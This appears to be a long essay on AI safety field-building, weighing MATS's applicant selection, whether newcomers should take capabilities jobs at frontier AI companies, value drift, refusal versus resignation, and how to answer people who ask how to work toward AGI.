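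Someone else thought Epoch's mistake was its choice of projects. A test of how well AI can operate a computer helps forecasters, but also helps a company that wants to train AI to do office work. On this view, a funder should worry more about whether an accelerationist could use what employees build than about what those employees believe.

It is unclear how common such cases are. In a LessWrong discussion about founders, someone speaking for MATS, evidently Kidd, knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that sell training environments or data to AI developers, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that selling these products had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more start-ups would do so within a year or two.

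### Selecting for motive

In 2023 MATS listed several ways it discouraged people who mainly wanted a career in AI. It advertised mostly through safety forums and job boards, required applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk, and paid much less than an industry internship, with a stipend of $4,800 a month that summer. According to MATS, 30% of the alumni it surveyed in 2024 would have taken part without a stipend.

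A low stipend deters fewer careerists once the programme is prestigious. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and about 4% in the summer of 2025. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. Both would also help someone apply to a capabilities team, where a few months' pay would more than make up for a modest stipend.

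Habryka believes that the programme now attracts many people who care little about the danger. He claimed that half the participants in recent cohorts could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called this incorrect, though he agreed that participants spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier. Someone who took part in both 2023 and 2025 thought there was some truth in the complaint. They had met some people in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about the danger, but found most of the participants very concerned.

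MATS tried to measure motive among the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme by asking them to rank risks from AI and scoring each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ranking. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants in the highest-scoring fifth had a 15.1% chance of being listed for admission by at least one mentor, compared with 3.8% for the lowest-scoring fifth. A randomly chosen listed applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65% of the time. The number of kinds of safety activity that applicants had taken part in predicted almost nothing about whether they were listed, perhaps because a count doesn't show how serious each activity was.

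The ranking exercise is easy to run, and the same analysis recommends keeping it, but it measures agreement with MATS. An ambitious applicant can learn the expected order of risks in an afternoon. MATS also checked the scores against mentors' choices, not later careers, so nobody knows whether applicants with high scores are less likely to go into capabilities. An internal memo argues for filtering more strictly on commitment to safety. MATS could test this idea in a few years by comparing the 2026 applicants' scores with the jobs they took.

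The participant from 2023 and 2025 suggested testing understanding instead. Applicants would have to explain, without internet access, why a system trained with rewards might come to seek power, for example. This would be harder to fake than a ranking and would leave room for people who disagree. But it would probably have admitted the founders of Mechanize, who knew the arguments well and rejected them. To exclude such people, a programme has to select for belief, which risks creating the bubble the Epoch employee warned about.

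Some mentors don't want to select for concern about extinction. One would prefer people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, and saw little sign of this interest in most projects at a recent MATS poster session.

### Choosing what to teach

A programme can also teach skills that are less useful for building AI, such as drafting rules for reporting AI accidents. MATS offers tracks in policy, technical governance and theory, though its largest area is experiments on existing models. But alignment teams need people who can run experiments, and Kidd says a growing number of mentors care mainly about this ability.

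One compromise is to teach more about the risks alongside the technical work, but few participants took much interest when MATS repeatedly offered workshops and reading groups on strategy. They have about three months to produce something that will help them win funding for an extension, and a finished experiment is easier to show than a better understanding of the problem. One mentor now selects people who would be content to sit and think for the whole period. MATS also made its early participants submit a plan that named a specific danger and explained how their project would reduce it. This requirement makes people connect their experiment to a risk, but it doesn't limit what they can do with their skills afterwards.

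MATS could stop favoring fast programmers, whom capabilities teams also want, without admitting weaker researchers. MATS (2026) reviewed applications and mentors' ratings across several cohorts and found that scores on CodeSignal, an automated programming test, strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how highly mentors rated participants' work. The review recommends giving the test less weight for that reason alone.

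### Finding jobs outside the companies

Good intentions and safety training are of limited use if the only job offer comes from a capabilities team. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* argued that governments need more help finding technical talent than frontier companies do, because the companies are popular and pay well. MATS participants generally liked the idea of working for a government AI institute or a group that tests models, but preferred to continue their current research. The commenter replied that MATS could change this preference, since it partly reflects whom MATS selects and what it offers them.

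Whether people can do good work outside the frontier labs depends on their field. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most interpretability research doesn't require the newest models, because freely available models a little behind the frontier are now good enough. He thinks research on how weak systems can supervise stronger ones benefits more from the newest models, because some of the worrying behavior may not appear in weaker models. A programme could therefore steer interpretability trainees toward non-profits without hindering their research much, but the same move would hinder oversight research more.

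Jobs outside the companies are scarce, but alumni can create some. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. One is Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. An alumnus says it would not exist without MATS. Habryka is wary of encouraging young people to found organisations. He expects many to end up making "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments and selling them to large AI companies, because that is where the money is.

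After finding three of 18 participants unemployed, MATS proposed career coaching, backup plans and earlier attention to people at risk. Money could also help people wait for a suitable job. A LessWrong commenter suggested a kind of insurance for people who try to start a training programme and fail. It would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they couldn't find a decent job, though the commenter expected most to find one within months. A funder could make the same offer to trained safety researchers who would otherwise take capabilities jobs, at a cost of at most $300,000 per person and usually far less.

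### Tracking alumni

In 2024 MATS said it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, because the survey was incomplete, and would publish the results separately. Two years later it was still building a reliable system. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, MATS wrote that it spends tens of millions of dollars a year while its view of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst, who will start no later than December 2026, will collect and check career data and estimate what difference each additional fellow makes.

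MATS already has a good comparison group in its waiting list. For the summer of 2026, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on the list. Selection is imprecise: in three earlier cohorts, application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are therefore probably much alike, and MATS could follow both groups for five or ten years to see how many in each work on capabilities.

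One cohort would not be enough. If 10% of the fellows but only 5% of the waiting list went into capabilities, chance alone could easily explain the difference. Four cohorts of this size would probably be enough to detect a difference that large. The study would also have to classify jobs by what people do in them, and exclude or analyse separately anyone MATS later admitted from the waiting list.

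### If most alignment work doesn't help

In 2026 a member of Coefficient Giving's field-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, argued at length that recruiting and training remain underrated, and that many people now joining safety organisations would do more good by starting training programmes. One reader asked in response how many of the people these programmes train go on to speed up AI.

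One reply used the MATS survey and hypothetical numbers to argue that training programmes improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme trains 1,000 people and half go to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, or 7 to 1. The survey found far fewer than half working on capabilities, so the real ratio should improve more. The argument is right about the ratio, but the added capabilities researchers can still make AI arrive sooner.

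A critic then questioned what the survey counts as safety. The critic argued that people who work on current alignment methods should be counted as capabilities researchers if those methods fail on much more capable systems and mainly help companies move faster. Another commenter believed that most current alignment work is useless, as is most work in any field, and called it "a plus not a minus" if recent recruiting sends few people to frontier companies. This commenter thought safety-minded people do more good by helping others understand the situation and by building tools for cooperation between governments or companies.

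The more capabilities researchers one useful safety researcher can offset, the fewer useful safety researchers a programme has to produce to avoid doing net harm. In 2023 MATS estimated the ratio at 5 to 10, reasoning that many capabilities researchers work on things like image generation and that safety has more easy problems left. The MATS commenter of 2026 thought it was closer to 100. The comparison of working hours gives 20. Suppose eight of every nine alumni work in safety and one in capabilities, and that any safety researcher whose work doesn't help speeds up AI as much as a capabilities researcher does. The programme then breaks even if about 5% of its safety alumni do useful work at a ratio of 20 to 1, or about 19% at 5 to 1.

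Someone who thinks most alignment research is useless can therefore still support a programme like MATS. To oppose it on these numbers, they would have to think that almost none of the research helps, or that the useless research does more damage than ordinary capabilities work, for instance by persuading a company to release a dangerous model.

One participant in the debate guessed that half the people who enter the field in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and would put less money into the earliest stages of recruiting. The grantmaker replied that many recruits, including some university students, had begun useful work in under a year. She also expected field-building to speed up AI much less than it did in the past, because the industry now attracts so much money and talent without help from people worried about safety.

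Habryka accepted that field-building may have done more harm than good so far, given its part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thought that anyone who blames it for those companies should also credit it with a community that took the danger seriously early on. He believed the value of a programme depends on where it sends people. He distrusted programmes that place people where the incentives are to build stronger AI or gain personal power, and preferred those that place people where their main incentive is to help others see the situation accurately.

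### Recruiting people who already build AI

A programme can avoid much of this problem by recruiting people who already work on capabilities, since they have the skills whether or not it trains them. In the invented example, moving 500 capabilities researchers into safety leaves 9,500 in capabilities and 1,500 in safety, or 6.3 to 1. If their employers replace all of them with people from outside the field, the ratio is 6.7 to 1. Both are better than the 7 to 1 that results from training 1,000 newcomers and losing half of them to capabilities work.

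Experienced researchers also have the engineering experience that many trainees lack. MATS reports that at least 60% of the participants who answered a survey at the end of the 2024 extension worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned that leading companies ask for three to five years of engineering experience. Someone who has spent those years training models can start on a safety experiment almost immediately, but may need longer to learn which experiments would help us understand more dangerous systems.

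Few programmes seem to have made this their main aim. In 2023 about 10% of MATS participants were postdoctoral researchers. MATS wanted more senior people, but its advertising relied on the safety community to reach them, and it admitted that the community was not doing this well. A behavioral scientist once proposed studying which arguments persuade capabilities researchers to change fields and how to help them do it. Even researchers who are persuaded face practical obstacles, because moving to a non-profit usually means taking a large pay cut and losing access to the best models. Many will prefer to join a safety team at their current company. That is the easiest move to arrange, but their employer could later move them back to capabilities work.

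## Should a newcomer take a capabilities job in order to learn?

Many newcomers to safety research lack the engineering experience that safety teams ask for. Some plan to get it by working on capabilities at a frontier company for a few years and then switching to safety. If an average researcher brings AGI closer by only about four hours, these newcomers would do little harm before they switch. But the plan fails if they learn little that is useful for safety research, or if they never switch.

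### What eleven experts advised

For its survey on capabilities roles, 80,000 Hours chose 22 people who it knew held a range of views. The 11 published answers date from about 2022. Expert 8 cites attendance at a 2021 conference, and Expert 11 refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model.

Four of the eleven experts (1, 4, 8 and 10) would let a newcomer take a capabilities job to learn, mostly with conditions. Another four (3, 5, 7 and 9) advise against capabilities work by default, though none rules out every job that involves it. Expert 6 judges each project separately, and Expert 11 looks mainly at whether the employee can build trust between companies. Expert 2 answers a narrower question, defending alignment research that overlaps with capabilities. The even split doesn't show that the field was evenly divided, because 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and only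 half of them answered.

The experts disagree most about how bad faster progress is. Expert 3 thinks the harm far outweighs benefits such as knowing the state of the research or influencing colleagues, and that people who take these jobs weaken the message others send by refusing them. Expert 10 agrees that speeding up AI is bad but thinks effective altruists worry about it too much, because one engineer usually has little effect. Expert 4 finds considerations of similar size on both sides. For example, if AGI comes sooner, fewer companies will be building it at the critical time, but safety-minded employees will have had less time to rise to positions of influence.

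Expert 1 thinks an early-career engineer who can get into a frontier company, and would fit in better there than elsewhere, should probably join. At a junior level, they expect the skills to do more good than the work does harm, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful overall. This reasoning doesn't apply to jobs raising money or generating excitement about a company's results, which help the company a great deal and teach little that is useful in safety. Expert 4 also finds it acceptable to take a junior job to learn, but thinks someone who joins to lobby for safety should be very senior.

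Other experts care most about who sees the results. Expert 5 tells people to find a company that doesn't push the frontier or release its code, and ideally to get a clear statement that its research will always stay private. Expert 3 distrusts companies that promise to become secretive when it matters, and expects them to keep publishing their main insights until it is too late. Expert 11 accepts simple capabilities work at a small company if it stays behind the state of the art. Expert 6 applies the bottleneck test even to work that someone would learn from.

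| Condition | Experts who attach it |
|---|---|
| Keep important advances private | 3, 5, 6, 11 |
| Choose the team or project carefully, not just the company | 1, 6, 9 |
| Avoid work that creates excitement about AI | 1, 5 |
| Keep working or socialising with people outside who worry about AI | 1, 4 |
| Stay able to leave for work that does more good | 1, 10 |

Expert 4 treats outside ties as decisive, supporting a capabilities job for someone who maintains them and opposing it for someone who doesn't.

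### The position of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours used these answers and two later surveys in its review of jobs at frontier companies, published in June 2023 and last revised substantially in August 2024. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that mainly speeds up AI progress. It allows exceptions, but would accept an ordinary engineering or business job only for someone who trusts the company enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. It says that training larger models probably speeds up AI the most, and that fine-tuning finished models and building applications matter less, although good products attract investment.

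The review calls frontier companies some of the best places to learn about AI, and says that what people learn early in a career can matter more than what they achieve directly. But it cautions against taking a somewhat harmful job now in order to do more good later, because people can use that reasoning to justify unethical actions. It recommends trying hard to learn elsewhere first, for instance on a degree course, as a software engineer at a large technology firm, or at a company that builds medical applications of AI without advancing the frontier. It says that an absolute rule against taking a somewhat harmful job for the sake of later good would be too dogmatic.

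Applicants may also find that the job changes, as 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for something else. It warns that reassurances from current employees are biased, since people who believe in a company's decisions are more likely to work there. A company's large expenditures and binding deals are better evidence of its intentions.

The organisation's later advice takes more account of how soon AGI may arrive. In May 2026 its co-founder Ben Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that people who expect AGI soon should put less weight on learning, but shouldn't ignore it. By his estimate, a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the time spent in four or five years. He suggested planning at least five or ten years ahead, since useful work will probably remain after AGI arrives.

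A simple formula extends this to a year in a capabilities job. The number of years of safety work needed afterwards to make up for it is

(*c* + *h*) / *g*

where *c* is the safety work the person gives up during that year, *h* is the harm they do, and *g* is the gain in their later productivity. All three are measured against a normal year of safety work. On the earlier comparison of working hours, an average capabilities researcher costs the safety field about a twentieth of what they could have contributed, so *h* is 0.05.

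| Situation | *c* | *g* | Years needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could already do full-time safety work | 1 | 20% | 5.25 |
| The same, but learns much more | 1 | 50% | 2.1 |
| The same, but a safety job would have taught half as much | 1 | 10% extra | 10.5 |
| Cannot yet get a safety job | 0 | 20% | 0.25 |

In the first three cases, nearly all the harm comes from losing a year of safety work, and very little from speeding up AI. Taking the job makes most sense for people who can't yet contribute to safety, and least for those who could learn nearly as much in a safety job. If only three useful years remain, someone who could already do safety work would have to become over 50% more productive for the job to be worthwhile. The formula also assumes the person leaves after a year.

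By the autumn of 2026, some people at 80,000 Hours were more critical of capabilities jobs. Rob Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* called for more staff to object openly when their companies behave badly. In a separate appeal, he asked everyone at a frontier company to reconsider whether they were in the right job. He argued that helping with capabilities looked worse than before, especially if it hastened the arrival of AI that improves itself, and that commercial work needed their help less and less. He also saw new opportunities outside the companies. Wiblin was giving his own view, not revising the review. His argument probably applies even more strongly to newcomers, who have no position inside a company to use.

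### The case for never joining

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum always answers "No" when software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier company. The writer expects superhuman AI to be fatal unless somebody solves alignment first, and thinks no company is on course to do so. The writer thinks even someone who refuses capabilities work would do harm there, because most safety work at these companies makes it easier to build or justify the next model without solving the hard problems.

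The usual reason for joining anyway is access to the best models, computers and colleagues. The writer credits the companies with valuable research, including much of the world's work on interpretability, but argues that the companies will use any result that also helps capabilities. Employees may also have to leave their best ideas behind when they resign. A commenter asked how anyone would align the leading systems if the companies building them employed no alignment researchers. The writer thought capabilities staff could follow a complete manual if outsiders wrote one. But no such manual exists, and partial methods need people who can adapt them to a new model, so the commenter's argument is stronger here. However, it supports joining an alignment team more than it supports spending a few years on capabilities.

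Others hope to influence the company. To do that, the writer says, an employee has to reach a senior position, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push the company to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to matter. Many safety-minded people tried this at OpenAI and left. A commenter called the writer's argument "selectively applied fatalism", arguing that a company consists of people and their beliefs affect what it does.

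Google's history supports both of them. It let a Pentagon contract lapse after mass employee protests, which suggests that staff can change a company's decisions when enough of them act together. More recently, a researcher who has since left Google DeepMind persuaded Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The researcher also wrote a 25-page proposal and asked Dean to help stop Google's own military deal, but doesn't think Dean used his influence to do so. A newcomer would have less access to Dean than the researcher did, but could join a protest.

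Some people want to work inside an AI company so they can warn the public about an emergency. The writer objects that companies will keep their most sensitive information from junior staff, and that whistleblowers usually get only one chance. There may also be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders, so an employee could wait too long for better evidence. A resignation in September 2026 has since weakened the point about seniority. The Anthropic researcher who resigned was not senior and revealed no secrets, but drew worldwide attention because people outside cared that someone who built these systems was afraid of them.

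The writer once accepted the argument that newcomers should take capabilities jobs to learn, but changed their mind after a colleague pointed out how good applicants must be to get hired. Anyone a frontier company hires as a researcher can probably do good research elsewhere, and will find frequent staff changes and little mentoring at the company. Expert 1 disagrees about the mentoring, and 80,000 Hours says that people can learn a huge amount from any high-performing team. But the hiring standard is still a serious problem for the plan, because the people who would give up least by taking a capabilities job, those who can't yet do safety work, are also the least likely to get an offer.

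### Can anyone align a system they have never built?

A commenter on LessWrong made a stronger case for learning through capabilities work. The commenter argued that researchers must know how an AI learns and how it applies a concept to new situations in order to align it, and that those are questions about how to build it. People who try to improve an AI also soon discover that most promising ideas fail. The commenter had learned a lot this way and recommended that Yudkowsky spend six months training an AI to play Atari games.

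The commenter also predicted that Yudkowsky would then realise AGI was not imminent. That prediction has aged badly. The commenter doubted that language models would get far without new insights, but Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. The commenter evidently learned from building small systems how hard it is to improve them, but not how quickly a large industry would do it.

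Another participant agreed that people should test their ideas but denied that this required advancing the state of the art. A student can reproduce published results, check whether they hold under different conditions, and try out improvements. If an improvement is important, the student can keep it secret. This answers the argument well for someone studying alone or at a university. An employee can't easily do the same, because the company owns the work and expects to use it.

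The first commenter also worried about what would happen if the 20% of capabilities researchers who care most about alignment all moved to safety. The commenter guessed that this would slow progress by 5 to 10%, which fits the earlier estimate that 1% more researchers means 0.3% more progress. But the remaining researchers would care little about the danger, and none of them would press for caution as AGI approached. Critics replied that those who left could put the same effort into pressing the companies from outside. For one newcomer, both the slowdown and the loss of a cautious colleague are tiny, so this argument matters more to someone advising thousands of people.

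### How a job can change someone's mind

Value drift is a change in someone's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings rather than by arguments they would have accepted beforehand. Expert 4 imagines a person who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, befriends AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually this person agrees that the risk is exaggerated, though no argument for this would have convinced them at the start.

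Pay contributes to this even if nobody consciously compromises their principles for money. Frontier companies pay partly in shares that employees receive only after staying long enough, so leaving early can mean giving up a lot of money. Someone with a large mortgage also has a reason to hope that the company is doing good. Promotions have a similar effect. Expert 1 warns of people who stay in a comfortable capabilities job, keep getting promoted and never quite begin the safety work they came to prepare for.

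Friends and colleagues influence people in less obvious ways. Holly Elmore, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, says that trying to change the companies made some sense when they were small, but that a recruit is now one person among a thousand and "the influence goes entirely the other way". She thinks the worst effect is that people avoid criticising the companies because they have signed agreements, want to be hired one day, or trust friends who work there. One commenter disputed that corruption is inevitable and suspected that people seeking jobs in AI policy face even stronger pressure to keep quiet. Another noted that almost everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

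In the comments on *What just happened?* in 2026, the alignment researcher John Wentworth responded to Jan Kulveit's complaint that researchers get almost no credit for capabilities work they choose not to do. Wentworth agreed but thought this missed the main point. He said he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. He thought anyone who keeps the danger in mind will find it obvious that they should turn down the money. He suspected that people who weigh the money against the danger without finding the choice obvious are looking for an excuse.

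Kulveit replied that most people can't keep this up. He thinks the mind contains competing desires, such as those for money, status and power, and doesn't cleanly separate them from beliefs. People's beliefs therefore gradually shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and they rarely have to decide to risk everyone's life for a large salary. Intelligence doesn't prevent this, because clever people produce cleverer justifications. Some people resist by letting their fear of extinction overrule every other desire, but Kulveit considers this unhealthy and a poor state of mind for conceptual research. He would rather change the incentives so that doing the right thing requires less sacrifice.

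Wentworth thought this described most people accurately. He protects himself by treating the pull of conventional status as a sign of a trap, because he thinks following it leads to conformity rather than power. In principle he could teach this habit, but in practice people seem to learn it only from experience. Someone else was puzzled that Kulveit found refusal so hard, since almost nobody works at an AI company, but most people have never been offered a job at one. Kulveit's account suggests that turning down an offer is easier than leaving once you have the pay and friendships, so newcomers should set their conditions before they start.

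The direct evidence for value drift is mostly personal testimony. Ngo admits that closeness to power and prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once strongly downvoted a post that touched on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI. While working there, he avoided the thought that Sam Altman might be insincere. Ngo believes that he and his former colleague Daniel Kokotajlo eventually learned to deal with this kind of pressure, but that most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at it.

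Expert 1 has noticed that people at capabilities companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy. This could be because the job changes their views, or because optimists are more willing to take it. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking new employees how dangerous they think AI is, and then asking again two years later.

Two recent cases show that years at an AI company don't always remove a researcher's fear of AI. Jacob Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, most recently training new models according to SiliconANGLE, when he resigned in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who still helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, said in response that he and others there shared Coxon's worry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone can keep believing in the danger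 while working on or near it, so a newcomer who stays worried may still not leave.

Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to make leaving easier. One of Elmore's commenters suggested living on far less than the salary, keeping friends outside the company, and saying publicly, in advance, what would make one resign. Expert 1 favors alternating between companies and independent safety groups. A commenter on *What just happened?* would first require recruits to know the main arguments about extinction, and doubts that the average MATS participant knows them now. Nobody has tested whether any of these safeguards work, but a public commitment at least lets friends notice when someone has broken it.

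### Staying, refusing or resigning

A person who takes a capabilities job to learn may have to decide what to do if the company becomes reckless. Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, writing in a post that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. He left two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. The post had over 115 million views by the next day.

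That week a LessWrong post urged worried employees not to follow him, but to refuse harmful work and let the company fire them. The post argued that firing people for refusing on moral grounds would make a bigger headline and frighten managers, who depend on the trust of their staff. If the company negotiated instead, it might change something, and it would have no vacancy to fill with someone less scrupulous.

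Oliver Habryka replied that a rich company would move the employee to a harmless post and wait for a mistake that justified dismissal. Someone who resigns can choose when to leave and for what reason. Others pointed out that outsiders can easily verify a resignation, but can't tell whether an employee who stays on full pay is refusing anything. Refusal is also harder to explain when the assignment is ordinary safety work and the objection is to the company's whole direction. Coxon's case seems to favor resignation, partly because it prompted Hubinger to speak. But according to one commenter, Coxon had arranged newspaper coverage beforehand, so others shouldn't expect the same attention for an unplanned departure.

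Earlier resignations in 2026 had less effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February with a letter that Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked for its vagueness. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she feared the company's need for revenue would lead it to override its own rules. Her complaint was clear, but it was about advertising and privacy rather than extinction.

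A campaigner for democracy compared these choices with research by Pinckney and Trilling on how institutions respond when elected governments undermine democracy. People inside an institution who refused to cooperate succeeded in 67% of cases, against 33% for those who protested verbally. Campaigns that relied mainly on quiet persuasion won over the institution about 39% of the time, and campaigns that relied on pressure did worse than no campaign. These results only weakly support refusal over resignation, because the cases were few, the figures show only correlation, and an AI company can replace an engineer more easily than a government can replace a court.

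Staying is also more useful at some companies than at others. One researcher who advises employees usually tells them not to leave a company with very few safety staff, because nobody else there would put basic precautions in place. The researcher doesn't apply this to Anthropic, where many people would. Even where staying makes sense, speaking up can be risky. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with financial loss unless they promised not to criticise it. Wiblin reports that Google DeepMind has had staff sign contracts that forbid them from ever criticising Google. A newcomer should therefore read the contract before counting on being able to warn anyone.

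Expert 10 recommends spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, because managers listen more to good employees, and using the rest to ask questions and object. This advice is uncomfortable for newcomers who think the job is harmful, since it asks them to be good at work they consider harmful. One commenter on the September post likewise said that if refusal works best for respected employees, newcomers might conclude that they should join, do as they are told until they have earned some credibility, and then start refusing. The commenter thought almost nobody had the resilience to do this.

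Another commenter decided on their first day at OpenAI not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities, but they had an easygoing manager and an established reputation, and most newcomers have neither. Expert 1 suggests that newcomers ask for a place on a safety team instead of assuming they must choose between a capabilities job and no job. The best time to ask is before they accept, while the company still has to persuade them to come.

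## Should someone who asks how to work toward AGI be advised at all?

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades and helped popularise the term, says people often ask him what to study first if they want to work on AGI. He wants AGI to exist, so he published a guide. Researchers who fear AGI get the same question and can reply in at least five ways.

### Five replies

The adviser can refuse and say why, for example by writing, "I don't help people build AGI, because nobody knows how to control it." This takes a minute to write and gives the student nothing to study. Such refusals rarely appear in public, because people who don't want to answer a forum post usually ignore it.

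An adviser can try to talk the student out of the whole field. In *Will working here advance AGI?*, a LessWrong thread about which employers developers should avoid, one commenter advised against contributing to AI or anything it needs, including hardware, operating systems and compilers, except for people who would lose a lot by refusing. The commenter compared AI research to Napoleon's army, which offered young Frenchmen status and security while it spread destruction across Europe. Another LessWrong user advised people who can't keep their ideas about AI to themselves to stop thinking about AI, and perhaps take up a computer game.

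The adviser can also redirect the student to safety work. Jason Maskell, an engineer with over 30 years' experience in the games industry, had wanted for years to move into AGI. After reading *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, he wanted to help prevent one instead, and asked on LessWrong how he could. He got a reading list and a link to a job board, and began refreshing his machine-learning skills.

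Pointing newcomers only to standard public courses avoids personal advice, but choosing a course still involves taking sides. In *What would be the right path to learn AI?*, on Hacker News, one person recommended writing a tiny neural network from scratch, then networks that recognise digits and photographs, and then one that generates text. The safety community has its own public guides, such as *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, which is meant to take anyone "from zero to hero". One LessWrong commenter observed that people recommend radically different introductions depending on what they believe. A study guide listed *AGI Ruin* as an important resource, while a reviewer on the same site considered it badly confused.

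Finally, the adviser can help fully, with a personal study plan, comments on the student's projects and introductions to other researchers. According to Turing Post, the game developer John Carmack asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for a reading list and got about 40 papers, which Sutskever reportedly told him contained 90% of what mattered. Carmack left Meta in December 2022 to concentrate on AGI, and his company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in its first round, as the Canadian research institute Amii reported. The list probably wasn't decisive, since Carmack was already a famous programmer and also credits the work of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, with shaping his education in AI.

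### What three askers might do next

Suppose three students send the same message. One is committed to safety, one is undecided, and one is set on building AGI. The table shows what each student might do after each reply. Every entry is an assumption, though a few resemble real cases.

| Reply | Committed to safety | Undecided | Set on building AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and say why | Looks for another adviser | Reads about the danger, or dismisses the adviser | Studies elsewhere |
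| Discourage | May leave AI altogether | May choose another field | Studies elsewhere and avoids safety researchers |
| Redirect to safety work | Starts useful work sooner | Tries a safety project first | Skips the safety reading and learns the technical part |
| Only public courses | Learns slowly, without a mentor | Learns the skills and takes the best job offer | Learns the skills |
| Help fully | Starts useful work soonest | Learns fast and may follow the adviser's example | Saves time and may gain useful contacts |

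Advisers would have little reason to refuse a student they knew to be committed, but anyone can claim to be committed. In *Which ML skills are useful for finding a new AIS research agenda?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a software engineer with about 13 days of study asked what else to learn in order to find a new approach to alignment. A footnote added, "I don't intend to advance ML capabilities". Some readers still downvoted the post, and the engineer asked why, offering a form for anonymous answers. Nobody explained in the thread, so the votes may have had nothing to do with capabilities. Two people answered the original question. One recommended reading machine-learning papers, and the other recommended an older family of probabilistic models and explained which newer ideas it helps with. The footnote may well have been sincere, but if advisers helped only people who wrote one, everyone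 who wanted help would soon write one, whether or not they meant it.

Good advice mostly saves time for a student who is already set on building AGI. Suppose it saves one month of a ten-year career. An average capabilities researcher brings AGI about four hours closer over those ten years, so the advice brings it about two minutes closer. If the student becomes one of the 60 most productive researchers, the advice brings it nearly two hours closer. The harm is much greater if the student would otherwise never have entered the field, because the adviser is then responsible for the student's whole effect, which is about four hours for an average researcher and nine days for a top one. A reading list is unlikely to determine whether someone so determined enters the field, but an introduction to the right employer might.

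The undecided student matters most, because a reply could change what they do. The following invented numbers illustrate the choice by showing what 100 undecided students might do after each reply.

| Reply | Go into safety | Go into capabilities | Do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and say why | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Discourage | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| Redirect to safety work | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| Only public courses | 12 | 22 | 66 |
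| Help fully | 15 | 30 | 55 |

If one capabilities researcher undoes the work of *h* safety researchers, the value of a reply is

safety researchers − *h* × capabilities researchers

The earlier comparison of working hours puts *h* at about 1/20. At that value, redirecting is worth 19 safety researchers, helping fully is worth 13.5, and refusing is worth about 9. Refusing becomes better than helping fully once *h* exceeds 1/3, and discouraging becomes the least harmful reply once *h* exceeds 2. Two advisers who agree about how students would respond can therefore still give opposite replies, if one thinks faster AI does far more damage than the other does.

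The result also depends on the assumption that redirecting produces twice as many safety researchers as refusing. If it produced only 11 instead of 20, refusing would be better at any *h* above 1/3. Nobody has measured these responses. A careers service could start by asking people what they are doing two years after it advised them.

In *Will working here advance AGI?*, a commenter recommended working wherever a person could become best at machine learning, and readers voted against this advice. A student just starting research for a master's degree, who was trying to choose a career, thought it was the only way forward and asked the voters to explain. One person replied that working at such a company is a fairly sure way to get dangerous AGI sooner, and that there are many other ways to build skills, but didn't name any.

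### How experienced researchers answer

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice*, from the spring of 2023, comes close to giving full help to someone who asks how to work toward AGI. He tells newcomers who can code that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin deep learning research, and that they should learn by reproducing published papers and then trying to improve on them. He says most of the best mentors don't work on alignment, so a newcomer may have to find one outside the field. A future capabilities researcher could follow nearly all of this advice.

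Ngo did consider whether scalable oversight, one of the topics he recommended, would mainly advance capabilities. Models can often recognise a good answer without being able to produce one, and he thought closing this gap could help both capabilities and safety. Models may also recognise a flaw without being able to explain it to a person, and he thought closing that gap was clearly progress on alignment. By 2026, however, he had come to suspect that oversight methods would improve capabilities first. Even an adviser who thinks carefully about spillover can misjudge it, and someone who took Ngo's advice in 2023 may now be doing work he has doubts about.

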